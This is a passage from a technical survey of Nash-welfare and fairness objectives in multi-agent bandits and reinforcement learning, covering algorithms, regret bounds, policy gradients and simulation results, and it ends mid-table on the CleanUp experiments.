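The learner in that example would have chosen correctly if its table had contained a separate entry for "B has 10, A has nothing". The idea of adding accumulated rewards to the state predates the work on Nash welfare. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) traces it to a 2008 proposal by Geibel. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) turned it into reward-aware value iteration, an algorithm with a guarantee.

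They prove that the best achievable expected welfare depends on the history only through the current state $s$, the accumulated rewards $R$ and the number of steps left, $t$. Without discounting, it satisfies

$$V(s,R,0) = W(R), \qquad V(s,R,t) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\; V\big(s',\,R+r(s,a),\,t-1\big).$$

This is Bellman's backward calculation again. It applies the welfare function only at the end of the run, to the complete totals, and before that the planner averages over what may happen next. In the example with two payments, the state after the coin flip splits into two states, "A has 1" and "B has 1". The calculation gives the right action for each and a value of 1.

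The cost lies in the number of possible values of $R$. If every reward is 0 or 1, each agent's total after 100 steps is one of 101 whole numbers. That makes about 10,000 combinations for two agents and about $10^{10}$ for five, each of which needs its own entry for every state and step. For rewards that are not whole numbers, Peng and colleagues round each total down to a multiple of some $\alpha$ after every step. Rounding errors then add up to at most $\alpha$ per agent and step. If a change of $\delta$ in the totals never changes welfare by more than $\varepsilon$, they choose $\alpha = \delta/(TN)$ for a run of $T$ steps with $N$ agents. The resulting policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, and with $S$ states and $A$ actions the running time is of order

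$$S^2A\left(\frac{N\,T^2}{\delta}\right)^{N}.$$

This is polynomial in the number of states and actions but exponential in the number of agents, which is consistent with the hardness proof because the proof lets the number of agents grow without limit. A plan that distinguished every possible history would have to handle about $S^T$ histories. The calculations for different totals can run in parallel, and moving them to a graphics processor reportedly made them about 560 times faster. That speed-up would allow one or two more agents at most.

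The guarantee requires known transition probabilities and rewards that are fixed for each state and action. The paper sketches an extension that learns the transitions. Random rewards would complicate the problem, because the expected value of a nonlinear function of the rewards can't be calculated from their averages alone.

It also requires a welfare function that is not too steep, and the geometric mean is again a difficult case. When every other agent has a total of $T$, raising the last one from 0 to $\delta$ raises the geometric mean by $(T^{N-1}\delta)^{1/N}$. With five agents and 100 steps, this increase stays below 1 only if $\delta$ is below $10^{-8}$. Peng and colleagues illustrate their bound with a less steep function, $\sum_i \log(R_i+1)$. Even for this function, with an allowed error of 0.1, the factor multiplying $S^2A$ in their formula is about $10^{11}$ for two agents and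 $10^{32}$ for five.

Adding 1 inside the logarithm shifts every agent's zero point, which can change the outcome the planner prefers. Totals of 1 and 3 have a higher Nash welfare than totals of 0 and 8, since $1\times3=3$ and $0\times8=0$. With the added 1, the products become $2\times4=8$ and $1\times9=9$, so the planner prefers to leave one agent with nothing. The distortion is serious when totals are small and slight when they run into the hundreds.

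*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) also uses the enlarged state, but rewards the planner at each step with the increase in welfare from that step, $W(R+r)-W(R)$. These increases add up to the welfare of the final totals, so ordinary single-agent methods apply, including ones that learn from a fixed set of recorded runs. In the example with two payments, the first payment earns a reward of 0 and the second earns 1 if it goes to the other agent. Neural networks can then generalize between similar totals, which avoids the enormous table but loses the guarantee.

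### Equal prospects or equal outcomes

Maximizing the welfare of expected returns supports the claim that everyone has fair prospects before the run begins, while maximizing expected welfare supports the claim that outcomes are fair in each run.

In an example from Peng and colleagues, a taxi starts the day in neighbourhood A and has time for three rides there, two in neighbourhood B after driving over, or one in each. One ride in each has a geometric mean of 1, while serving only A or only B gives 0. If the taxi flips a coin each morning between serving only A and serving only B, A expects 1.5 rides and B expects 1, for a geometric mean of 1.22. The welfare of expected returns is therefore higher for the coin flip than for one ride in each, even though the coin flip's expected welfare is 0 because one neighbourhood has no taxi each day.

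Fan and colleagues choose expected welfare to exclude policies that are fair on average but unfair in every run. However, it gives the coin flip the lowest possible score, even though A expects more rides than under the balanced schedule and B expects just as many. This measure therefore violates Mandal and Gan's Pareto axiom, which compares policies by expected returns, so their proof that only Nash welfare satisfies the axioms does not support using expected welfare.

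Whether this is a flaw depends on whether an unequal day is bad even if the rides even out later. If it isn't, the issue is the length of the run. Over ten days, the expected geometric mean of average daily rides is 1.16 under the coin flip, compared with 1 under the balanced schedule. Alternating between A and B without a coin reaches 1.22 after two days. A planner who cares about outcomes over a month should treat the month as one run, and the two objectives will then mostly agree. Kim and colleagues cite the usual advice to use the welfare of expected returns for policies that run repeatedly and expected welfare for those that run once. The advice holds only if the same agents come back each time and later gains make up for earlier losses, and three rides on Tuesday do little for a neighbourhood that needed a ride to hospital on Monday.

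If an unequal day is bad because going without hurts more than an extra ride helps, the harm falls on each agent separately. The sum of logarithms, which Kim and colleagues use as their Nash welfare, captures only this kind of harm. Its expected value is the sum of the agents' expected logarithms, so it doesn't depend on whether the agents are well off at the same time. For example, one policy might give both agents 1 or both agents 2 with equal probability, while another gives one agent 1 and the other 2, with a coin flip deciding who gets which. The expected sum of logarithms is the same for both policies, but the expected geometric mean is 1.5 for the first and about 1.41 for the second.

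So someone who objects to inequality within a run as such should use the geometric mean. The versions of Nash welfare rank fixed outcomes identically, but they differ on risk, so they are not interchangeable. If both agents can have 4 for certain, or take a gamble that gives them 1 each or 6 each with equal probability, the expected geometric mean is higher for the certain outcome (4 versus 3.5), while the expected product is higher for the gamble (18.5 versus 16).

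To achieve fair outcomes, the policy also has to keep a record of what each agent has received, and it will treat people in the same situation differently because of that record. Fair prospects require no record, but the people affected have to trust the lottery, because an agent who got nothing cannot tell from one run whether she was unlucky or never had a chance.

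## Regret bounds and gradient methods for Markov decision processes

The convex programme over occupancy measures finds the Nash-optimal policy only if the planner knows the transition probabilities. Otherwise, a learner has to estimate them from the episodes it runs. Mandal and Gan proved regret bounds for this case.

The learner runs $T$ episodes of $H$ steps in an MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions, and chooses a policy before each episode. It is given the agents' reward functions, whose values lie between 0 and 1, so each agent's value lies between 0 and $H$. Welfare is the product of the $N$ agents' values, and regret is the sum of the welfare lost in each episode.

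### Planning with the most favourable model

The learner keeps a record of where each action led. Let $n_t(s,a)$ be the number of times it took action $a$ in state $s$ before episode $t$, and let $\hat P$ be the observed frequencies of the next states. A model $P$ counts as plausible if, for every state and action,

$$\sum_{s'}\big|P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{4S\log(SAt/\delta)}{\max\{1,n_t(s,a)\}}}.$$

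With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true model is plausible in every episode. The margin is very wide at first. Two distributions differ by at most 2 in this measure, but with 100 states, 5 actions and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin in episode 10,000 is above 2 for any action that the learner has tried fewer than about 1,840 times.

In a bandit, the learner can be optimistic about every agent separately by raising each agent's estimated means. It can't do this with transitions, because all agents share them. Suppose an action leads either to a state that rewards agent 1 or to one that rewards agent 2, with unknown probabilities. Any model that is better for agent 1 is then worse for agent 2. The learner therefore searches over models and policies together, and picks the pair with the highest Nash welfare:

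$$(\tilde P_t,\pi_t) = \arg\max_{P\ \text{plausible},\ \pi}\ \prod_{i=1}^N V_i(\pi;P).$$

The candidate pairs include the true model with its best policy. As in the UCB algorithms, the predicted welfare of the chosen pair is therefore at least the best achievable welfare. If the chosen policy achieves less welfare than predicted, the data it produces shrink the margins.

To compute the pair, Mandal and Gan make the choice of model part of the policy. In their extended MDP, an action consists of an ordinary action and a plausible distribution over next states. They first relabel the states, so that the same state at steps 3 and 7 counts as two states and no episode can visit a state twice. The logarithm trick still works, but the programme now has infinitely many variables, one for each plausible distribution, and only finitely many constraints. They therefore solve the dual problem, which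 has finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints. The ellipsoid method can solve such a problem as long as some routine can find a violated constraint. Here the routine finds, for each state and action, the plausible distribution with the highest expected future value, which is an easy convex problem.

The published dual also requires the agents' multipliers to sum to at least 1, which looks like a leftover from the max-min version. At the optimum, agent $i$'s multiplier is $1/V_i$, so two agents with values of 50 each have multipliers that sum to 0.04. The constraint would exclude this optimum, so an implementation should drop it.

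For the Gini function, Mandal and Gan's method takes time that grows like $N^{O(N)}$, because it uses one constraint for every ordering of the agents. A smaller formulation avoids this by using as variables the probabilities of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and then moving to $s'$. There are only $HS^2A$ of these variables, and the plausibility condition is linear in them. The Gini function is a weighted sum of the totals of the $k$ worst-off agents, for $k$ from 1 to $N$, and a standard linear programming technique expresses each total with about $N$ extra constraints. Optimistic planning therefore takes polynomial time for the Gini function too.

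### The upper and lower bounds

Because of the optimism, the regret in an episode is at most the welfare of $\pi_t$ in the model $\tilde P_t$ minus its welfare in the true model $P^\star$. The telescoping argument from the bandit proofs turns this into a sum of errors in the agents' values. The other factors in each term can now be as large as $H$ instead of 1, so

$$\Big|\prod_i V_i(\pi_t;\tilde P_t)-\prod_i V_i(\pi_t;P^\star)\Big| \le H^{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^N\big|V_i(\pi_t;\tilde P_t)-V_i(\pi_t;P^\star)\big|.$$

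A misjudged transition can change an agent's total by at most $H$, so the error in her value is at most $H$ times the sum of the margins along the episode. As with a bandit arm, the margins for a state-action pair visited $n$ times add up to at most about $2\sqrt{Sn}$ over the whole run. There are $HT$ visits and $HSA$ relabelled pairs, so the margins for all pairs add up to order $HS\sqrt{AT}$, and each agent's errors add up to order $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$. Multiplying by $N H^{N-1}$ gives the bound for Nash welfare, $NH^{N+1}S\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithmic factors.

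The written proof uses $S$ for the number of relabelled states, which would add a factor of $H$. The count above avoids that factor because each state can lead only to the $S$ states of the next step. If the rewards are also unknown, the learner adds a confidence set for them, and the order of the bound does not change.

Errors in the agents' values change the minimum and the Gini function by at most the largest error for any one agent. Their regret bound is therefore $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$ for any number of agents.

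Mandal and Gan prove the lower bound by adapting a hard problem from single-agent theory. All but two of the states form a tree with branching factor $A$, so the learner's first few actions pick a leaf. Every action at a leaf leads either to a good state, where all $N$ agents get 1 per step, or to a bad state, where they all get 0. Each outcome has probability $\tfrac12$, except that one action at one leaf leads to the good state with probability $\tfrac12+\Delta$. Once the process reaches the good or bad state, it tends to stay there for a long time.

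This is a bandit with about $SA$ arms in disguise, so by the same argument as for bandits, the learner misses the better action in a constant fraction of the episodes if $\Delta$ is about $\sqrt{SA/T}$. Each miss costs

$$\Big(\big(\tfrac12+\Delta\big)^N-\big(\tfrac12\big)^N\Big)H^N \ \ge\ N\Delta\Big(\frac H2\Big)^N,$$

which adds up to a regret of order $N(H/2)^N\sqrt{SAT}$.

The proof takes the expected time in the good state to be $H$, but it is only a constant fraction of $H$, and the $N$-th power of that constant also shrinks exponentially in $N$. The stated bound holds if the good and bad states last until the end of the episode and $H$ is much larger than $N$ times the depth of the tree.

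### How much of the exponential is a matter of units

The lower bound grows exponentially because of the scale of the product. If each agent can get up to $H$, the product can be as large as $H^N$, and regret is measured in the same units. Conflict between agents does not cause this growth, since all the agents in the tree have identical rewards.

Dividing every return by $H$ puts values and welfare between 0 and 1. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but it reduces product regret by a factor of $H^N$ and regret in the minimum or the Gini function by a factor of $H$.

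| | Nash product | Minimum and Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound as stated | $NH^{N+1}S\sqrt{AT}$ | $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$ |
| Upper bound after rescaling | $NHS\sqrt{AT}$ | $HS\sqrt{AT}$ |
| Lower bound as stated | $N(H/2)^N\sqrt{SAT}$ | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ |
| Lower bound after rescaling | $N2^{-N}\sqrt{SAT}$ | $\sqrt{SAT/H}$ |

After rescaling, the upper bound for Nash welfare is only $N$ times the bound for the other two objectives. With 5 agents, 20 steps, 100 states, 5 actions and a million episodes, the original formula gives about $7\times10^{13}$, and the rescaled one about 22 million. Neither is informative at this size, since rescaled regret can't exceed the number of episodes. Even without constants and logarithms, the rescaled formula falls below that limit only after about 500 million episodes.

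The rescaled lower bound shrinks exponentially with $N$, but this is also an artefact of the tree and doesn't show that learning gets easier as agents join. Even the best policy there gives each agent only about half of the maximum, so the product is close to $2^{-N}$. If ordinary actions instead lead to the good state with probability $1-1/N$, the product stays near $1/e$. Outcomes this close to certain vary less, so the gap that the learner can't detect shrinks to about $\sqrt{SA/(NT)}$. But the gap affects all $N$ factors, so each time the learner misses the best action, the regret grows by about $N/e$ times the gap. The total regret is then of order $\sqrt{NSAT}$, provided that $T$ is at least about $NSA$ and the episodes are long compared with $N$ times the depth of the tree.

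The rescaled regret must therefore grow at least as fast as $\sqrt N$ but need not grow faster than $N$, so the exponential factor came entirely from how regret was scaled. Using the same probabilities in a one-state problem gives a lower bound of order $\sqrt{NKT}$ for bandits in which the agents' rewards rise and fall together. The efficient algorithm by Jones and colleagues matches this bound up to logarithmic factors and a lower-order term.

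In Mandal and Gan's extension to agents with separate actions, there are $A^N$ joint actions, so the regret bound has a factor of $A^{N/2}$ in place of $\sqrt A$. Rescaling the rewards doesn't remove this exponential factor, because the learner must learn what each joint action does.

### What is known for the geometric mean

In the tree, the geometric mean equals each agent's value. Missing the better action in an episode therefore adds about $\Delta H$ to the regret, and the total regret is about $H\sqrt{SAT}$ for any number of agents.

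Other MDPs are harder. The bandit with an arm that almost never gives a reward becomes an MDP if each arm is an action that leads to a rewarding state with a tiny, unknown probability. The lower bound of order $T^{(N-1)/N}$ therefore applies here too, even though the learner knows the reward functions.

Mandal and Gan's algorithm does learn under the geometric mean, although they don't state a bound for it. The pair of model and policy with the highest product also has the highest geometric mean. For non-negative numbers $x\ge y$, $x^{1/N}-y^{1/N}$ is at most $(x-y)^{1/N}$. Applying this to each episode and averaging gives a rescaled regret of order

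$$\big(NHS\sqrt A\big)^{1/N}\,T^{\,1-1/(2N)}.$$

For ten agents, this bound grows as $T^{0.95}$, while the lower bound grows as $T^{0.9}$. Bandit algorithms with ordinary margins had the same gap, which Zhang and colleagues closed by using margins that shrink near zero. None of the papers discussed here does the same for unknown transitions.

The faster rate again holds if every policy gives every agent a value of at least $cH$. The derivative of the rescaled geometric mean with respect to each agent's value is then at most $1/(Nc)$, so the errors in the $N$ values add up to a regret of order $HS\sqrt{AT}/c$, which doesn't grow with the number of agents.

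### Guarantees under other assumptions

Mandal and Gan compute welfare in each episode and sum it over episodes. When welfare is the minimum of the agents' values, they also consider a weaker kind of regret, which sums each agent's values over all episodes before taking the minimum. An agent's high value in one episode can then offset its low value in another, which suits agents who stay for the whole run. Their algorithm for this case is a game between two learners, where one chooses policies to maximize a weighted sum of rewards and the other sets the weights to keep that sum low, which shifts weight to agents who are behind. The regret is of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$, a factor of $H$ less than before, as long as $N$ is at most $S^2A/\log A$.

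Two earlier papers go further and apply a welfare function to the agents' average rewards over one unbroken run of $T$ steps. *Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, 2019) assumes that the welfare function is concave with a bounded slope. It also assumes that the MDP is communicating, meaning that for any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second in finite expected time. The diameter $D$ is the longest such time over all pairs of states, using the fastest policy for each pair.

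A single fixed rule can fail in this setting. Suppose each step spent waiting at one station rewards agent 1, each step at a second station rewards agent 2, and moving between them takes one step without a reward. A rule that leaves a station with probability 0.01 at each step wastes about 1% of the steps, however long the run, and a rule that never leaves gives one agent nothing. The learner does better by making its visits longer as the run goes on. Switching about $\sqrt T$ times in $T$ steps wastes a fraction $1/\sqrt T$ of them and keeps the imbalance between the agents to about the same fraction.

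Cheung's algorithm maximizes a weighted sum of rewards, using the slopes of the welfare function as weights. To control switching, it updates the weights only when the accumulated change passes a threshold. He proves that the gap to the best possible long-run welfare goes to zero. His conditions cover the minimum and the Gini function, which are both concave with bounded slopes, although Mandal and Gan, citing another 2019 paper by him, write that his objectives cannot capture the fairness measures they study.

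Agarwal and Aggarwal (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Joint Optimization of Multiple Rewards*, make the same two assumptions about the welfare function and also assume a finite diameter. Their learner doesn't look for the most favourable model. It draws one at random from a probability distribution that represents its current beliefs, and uses the best policy for that model. They state a regret per step of order

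$$NDSA\sqrt{\frac AT}.$$

Their policies depend only on the current state, and assuming a finite diameter looks too weak for such policies. With two stations, the occupancy programme's solution spends half the time at each, but the policy read off from it stays put at both, so a run that follows it never reaches the other station. Cheung notes that policies of this kind are sufficient under the stronger unichain assumption, which says that every policy ends up in a single recurring set of states.

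Nash welfare fits neither paper's conditions without a change:

| Objective, for values between 0 and 1 | Concave | Bounded slope |
|---|---|---|
| Product | No | Yes |
| Geometric mean, two or more agents | Yes | No |
| Sum of logarithms | Yes | No |
| Sum of $\log(\nu+V_i)$, with $\nu>0$ | Yes | Yes, at most $1/\nu$ per agent |

Mandal and Gan avoid this problem by planning with the logarithm, which is concave, and measuring regret in terms of the product, which has a bounded slope. Agarwal and Aggarwal list proportional fairness, the networking term for maximizing the sum of logarithms, among their main applications. Their theorem covers this objective only if each agent's average reward stays above some floor or if the objective includes an offset such as $\nu$, which shifts every agent's zero point.

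*Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a regret bound for the $\alpha$-fairness family of objectives. Each objective sums $V_i^{1-\alpha}/(1-\alpha)$ over the agents, or $\log V_i$ when $\alpha=1$. It ranks policies as the $p$-mean with $p=1-\alpha$ does, so $\alpha=1$ corresponds to Nash welfare.

For $\alpha\ge1$, worst-case regret in this objective can grow more slowly than $T$ only if values have a positive lower bound. Without one, a learner that has seen no reward from the arm that almost never gives one can again do no better on average than play all $K$ arms equally, which gives the first agent $1/K$ of what the best arm would. The regret per episode is then $\log K$ for $\alpha=1$ and more for larger $\alpha$, however small the arm's probability of reward, so total regret is proportional to $T$. The geometric mean is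 easier because the same mistake adds less regret as that probability falls.

All of these bounds are for problems small enough to list every state. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) allows many more states by assuming that known features of states and actions determine the transition probabilities through an unknown matrix. Its algorithm maximizes a concave function of the occupancy measure and comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum after order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ episodes if it uses fresh data for every policy. If it reuses old data, order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ episodes are enough, up to an error that depends on the class of policies.

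Log Nash welfare is concave in the occupancy measure, but it violates the theorem's other conditions. Lin and colleagues require the objective's gradient to be bounded and to change at a bounded rate. They also require the objective to be a sum of separate terms, one for each step, and each component of its gradient to depend on a single entry of the occupancy measure. For log Nash welfare, the gradient component for action $a$ in state $s$ is $\sum_i r_i(s,a)/V_i$, and each $V_i$ depends on every step and every rewarding state. This may be easy to fix, since a learner can estimate the $N$ values $V_i$ by averaging returns, without estimating the whole occupancy measure, but the published theorem doesn't cover that approach.

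### The gradient of log Nash welfare

In large problems, practitioners usually represent the policy by a neural network with parameters $\theta$ and improve it in small steps in the direction that raises the objective fastest. For log Nash welfare, this direction follows from the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\theta \log\prod_{i=1}^N V_i = \sum_{i=1}^N\frac{\nabla_\theta V_i}{V_i}.$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning already provides an estimate of each $\nabla_\theta V_i$. By the policy gradient theorem, it is the expected sum, over the steps of a run, of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ times $Q_i(s_t,a_t)$, the reward that agent $i$ can expect from that action onwards. Substituting gives

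$$\nabla_\theta \log\prod_i V_i = \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{Q_i(s_t,a_t)}{V_i}\Big].$$

An update therefore makes an action more likely in proportion to a weighted sum of its benefits to the agents. The weights are again $1/V_i$, so a badly off agent's weight falls as her value rises.

The gradient of the product points in the same direction as the gradient of its logarithm, but its length is multiplied by the product. If 20 agents each have a value of 0.1, that factor is $10^{-20}$, and learning would practically stop. Agarwal and Aggarwal use the same chain rule in a neural-network method for any differentiable welfare function. Their regret bound covers only the version that learns the transition probabilities.

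The weights are valid only near the current policy. If the learner kept them fixed and maximized the weighted sum, it could jump to a policy that gives some agent nothing, as in the example where the correct weights made two choices tie. The learner therefore has to take small steps and recompute the weights as it goes.

The learner also has to estimate each agent's weight, which is the inverse of her value, and the inverse of an unbiased estimate is biased upwards. For example, if an agent gets 1 in a fifth of all runs and 0 otherwise, her weight should be 5. If the learner estimates her value from ten separate runs, the estimated weight averages about 5.8 when at least one run gives her a reward. There is about an 11% chance that none does, which makes the weight infinite. An agent who gets 0.2 in every run has the same value but always gets the correct weight, so noise alone can increase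 an agent's influence.

Using the same runs for the numerator and the denominator reverses the problem. For an agent whose return is 0 or 1, the ratio is then the average of the summed terms $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ over the runs in which her return is 1. This is correct on average when there are such runs. When there are none, the ratio is 0/0, and a learner that skips it ignores her in that update. If she succeeds in 1% of runs and each update uses ten runs, this happens in about 90% of updates, so she has about a tenth of the influence she should have. Larger batches reduce both biases. So does a second network that estimates values from many past updates, though its estimates lag behind the current policy.

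No estimator helps when an agent gets no reward in any run. Her weight is infinite in theory, but the data contain no information about which actions would help her.

### Policy-gradient designs from 2026

Two papers from 2026 apply this gradient to Markov games, in which every agent has its own policy and chooses its own actions. Both average the agents' log values over starting states, so the objective favours fairness within each starting state separately. Suppose the fair coin in the earlier example, which sends the run left or right, decides the starting state. The objective then favours rewarding A and B equally often on the left, although always rewarding B there gives higher welfare over the two sides together. The weights also depend only on the values at the start of a run and stay fixed throughout it, so the policy does not respond to what each agent has received so far.

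Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, give agent $i$ the objective

$$\log V_i + \alpha\sum_{j\neq i}\log V_j,$$

where $\alpha$ measures altruism and is unrelated to $\alpha$-fairness. At $\alpha=0$ each agent is selfish, and at $\alpha=1$ all agents maximize Nash welfare.

They first ask how much altruism makes cooperation stable in one-step games. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 1. Cooperation is an equilibrium if defecting doesn't raise a player's objective, which requires

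$$\alpha \ge \frac{\log 4-\log 3}{\log 3-\log 1}\approx 0.26.$$

This result, like others about Nash welfare, depends on where zero utility is set. If both players receive an extra 10 whatever they do, the threshold rises to about 0.44.

For longer games, Xu and colleagues subtract a baseline from each $Q_j$, which reduces noise without changing the expected gradient. The result is the advantage $A_j$, an action's value to agent $j$ minus the average value over the policy's actions. Each agent then updates its policy using a weighted sum of the terms $A_j/V_j$. Fair MAA2C uses this sum in a standard actor-critic method, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates values. Fair MAPPO uses it in proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy changes in each update. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that either algorithm converges, and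 that the usual argument for steady improvement may not hold with the new advantage.

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, supply such a proof for a related algorithm. All agents share the $\alpha$-fair objective, with an offset $\nu$ added to every value, and the combined advantage is

$$\sum_{j=1}^N\frac{A_j}{(\nu+V_j)^\alpha}.$$

The agents update their policies one at a time in random order, and each update accounts for the changes others have already made. Each agent maximizes the estimated gain in the shared objective minus a penalty for moving away from its old policy. If the penalty is large enough, the true gain is at least this difference. The difference is zero if the agent keeps its old policy, so its maximum is never negative and the shared objective never falls.

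The offset keeps the weights finite, but a small offset requires a very large penalty. The constant in front of the penalty is

$$\frac{4N\alpha A_{\max}^2}{\nu^{1+\alpha}(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{4N\gamma A_{\max}}{\nu^{\alpha}(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in absolute value and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For $\alpha=1$, two agents, $A_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, it is about 160,000 with an offset of 1 and about 800 million with an offset of 0.01. Steps that satisfy the theorem would then be extremely small. The practical versions, $\alpha$-fair HATRPO and $\alpha$-fair HAPPO, replace the penalty with looser limits on each update and estimate the advantages from samples, so the proof doesn't cover them.

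Even the exact algorithm may not reach the highest Nash welfare. Xu and colleagues prove convergence to Nash equilibria of the shared objective, where no agent can raise it by changing only its own policy. Suppose two agents each choose left or right. Each gets 1 if both choose left, 2 if both choose right, and 0.1 if they choose differently. If both start with left, either one switching alone lowers the product of their rewards from 1 to 0.01, so they stay there, although both choosing right would give 4. A central planner who chooses joint actions would avoid this problem but would have to search $A^N$ of them.

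## Simulation experiments in bandits and reinforcement learning

The regret bounds for Nash welfare are worst-case bounds, and with their constants included, most of them are too large to be informative at realistic problem sizes. Simulations give actual numbers for particular problems. They also provide the main evidence for methods without guarantees, such as Welfare Q-learning and the neural-network algorithms.

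### Regret over half a million rounds

Jones and colleagues compared their efficient UCB algorithm, which uses optimistic means, with Hossain and colleagues' UCB algorithm, which adds a bonus to welfare. Every reward was 0 or 1. They set each agent's mean reward from each arm by subtracting a random amount, averaging 0.04, from 1, so a typical arm gave a typical agent a reward of 1 96% of the time. The regrets below are in product Nash welfare.

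| Agents, arms | Best welfare per round | Optimistic means, 200,000 rounds | Bonus on welfare, 200,000 rounds | Optimistic means, 500,000 rounds | Bonus on welfare, 500,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2 | 0.9428 | 1,222 | 1,226 | 1,806 | 1,832 |
| 20, 4 | 0.6353 | 8,313 | 10,801 | 15,322 | 21,655 |
| 80, 8 | 0.0808 | 4,521 | 5,230 | 9,966 | 12,874 |

After 500,000 rounds, the newer algorithm's regret is 1% lower with 4 agents, 29% lower with 20 and 23% lower with 80. Each result is an average over 5 random tables of means according to the text, but over 10 according to the caption. Jones and colleagues report no spread for the regrets, so the 1% difference could be due to chance.

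Both algorithms ran with smaller margins than their proofs require. Jones and colleagues searched for the multipliers that worked best, which were 0.5 for their own margins and 0.8 for the older algorithm's bonus. In the earlier example with 20 agents and 4 arms, halving the margins means that an arm that gives an agent 0.95 on average needs about 5,300 pulls instead of 14,000 before her optimistic mean drops below 1.

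The older algorithm's objective is also harder to maximize, because it can have several local maxima. Jones and colleagues let the algorithm search longer for the best lottery, but the regret curves were still unstable. The comparison therefore reflects both how well each algorithm learns and how well it can compute its lottery.

The older algorithm did better at first, because the newer one plays all arms equally until some optimistic mean drops below 1. With 4 agents, this phase lasted about 7,500 rounds, and the newer algorithm was reliably ahead only after about 25,000. A committee that makes one decision a day would take 68 years to reach 25,000 rounds. With 80 agents, the older algorithm was hardly ever ahead.

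Between 200,000 and 500,000 rounds, regret should grow by a factor of about 1.6 if it grows like $\sqrt T$, and by 2.5 if it grows linearly. The newer algorithm's factor is 1.5 with 4 agents, 1.8 with 20 and 2.2 with 80. Jones and colleagues describe its 80-agent curve as $\sqrt T$-shaped, but with a factor of 2.2 it seems not to have reached that phase yet. The older algorithm's factor with 80 agents is almost exactly 2.5.

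The regrets for 80 agents also show how hard product regret is to interpret. The best welfare is only 0.0808, even though it corresponds to a geometric mean of about 0.97. The newer algorithm loses about 0.02 per round on average, a quarter of the best welfare, but this lowers the geometric mean only from 0.969 to about 0.966. The older algorithm lowers it to about 0.964. The 23% difference in product regret between the two algorithms thus amounts to roughly 0.001 in a typical agent's expected reward.

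These problems contain little conflict between agents. When all rewards are close to 1, the logarithm of their product is roughly minus the sum of the agents' shortfalls from 1, so the arm with the largest total reward also has nearly the highest Nash welfare. With 80 agents, the best lottery improves on that arm by at most about 7% on average. An ordinary bandit algorithm that maximizes the sum might therefore have done just as well, but Jones and colleagues didn't include one. Their experiment tests learning speed, and a problem with two opposed groups of agents would have been a better test of fairness.

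### Welfare Q-learning in two grid worlds

Fan and colleagues tested Welfare Q-learning in two environments where conflict is built in. They averaged the results over 50 runs, with episodes of 10,000 actions, and compared the algorithm with three others:

- A learner that maximizes a weighted sum of the agents' rewards, with the weights that gave the highest Nash welfare in a grid search.
- A mixture that learns the best policy for each agent separately and switches between these policies after a fixed number of steps.
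- A stationary version of Welfare Q-learning, which uses the same table but ignores what the agents have already received.

In the first environment, a taxi carries one passenger at a time between fixed origin-destination pairs. Each pair counts as one agent and gets a reward of 30 for every delivery. Welfare Q-learning had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total reward. The weighted-sum learner had the highest total reward and the lowest Nash welfare, because it served the pairs with the shortest trips and neglected others. None of the weights tried in the grid search made it serve every pair.

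In the taxi environment, the mixture came close to Welfare Q-learning after a search found that switching every 227 steps worked best. Serving one pair for a while before moving on works well there, but a policy without memory cannot do this. It has to drive a long loop through all the pairs to serve everyone, and the stationary version did worse on both measures.

In the second environment, the learner collects gold, gems and swords that appear and disappear at random on a 5-by-5 grid, and each type of resource counts as one agent. Welfare Q-learning again had the highest Nash welfare. The mixture did worse here because it passes nearby resources while pursuing another one.

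Fan and colleagues also used this environment to test the ratio axiom. When all resources had the same value, the weighted-sum learner tended to neglect swords. When they raised the value of a sword to 50, that learner collected swords and ignored gems. Welfare Q-learning gathered roughly the same mix in both cases, as it should if units don't matter.

The zero point still matters, and the taxi's rewards show how easily a designer can shift it by accident. Trying to pick up or drop off a passenger in the wrong place subtracts 10 points from every agent's reward. This penalty is meant to train the driver, but it enters the product as if every customer had suffered a loss. Fan and colleagues had to search only policies with non-negative totals, and they added a small constant to each total before taking logarithms.

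Good results in these environments don't contradict the proof that maximizing expected Nash welfare is computationally hard. The proof relies on indivisible items that may be large, whereas a taxi that makes many equal deliveries can correct an imbalance on its next trip. None of the three competitors computes the optimal policy either, so the experiments rank the methods but don't measure how far the best one is from optimal. Welfare Q-learning took longer to settle as the number of agents grew, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether any method could avoid this. The curves plot average welfare, so they can't show whether the table entries converge, as the doubtful theorem claims.

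### Fairness objectives in the CleanUp game

Two papers from 2026 tested neural-network methods in games where every agent chooses its own actions. In CleanUp, agents earn rewards by picking apples, which stop growing when a nearby river gets too dirty. Cleaning the river earns no reward and takes time away from picking, so each agent would prefer that others do it.

In their paper on altruism, Xu and colleagues trained seven agents in episodes of 100 steps. Each agent had its own networks and observed only its surroundings. The experiments compared two objectives, each shared by all agents, namely proportional fairness (the sum of the agents' log values) and the plain sum of values.

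| Objective | Apples per episode | Who picked apples | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional fairness | about 120 | all seven, in similar amounts | low |
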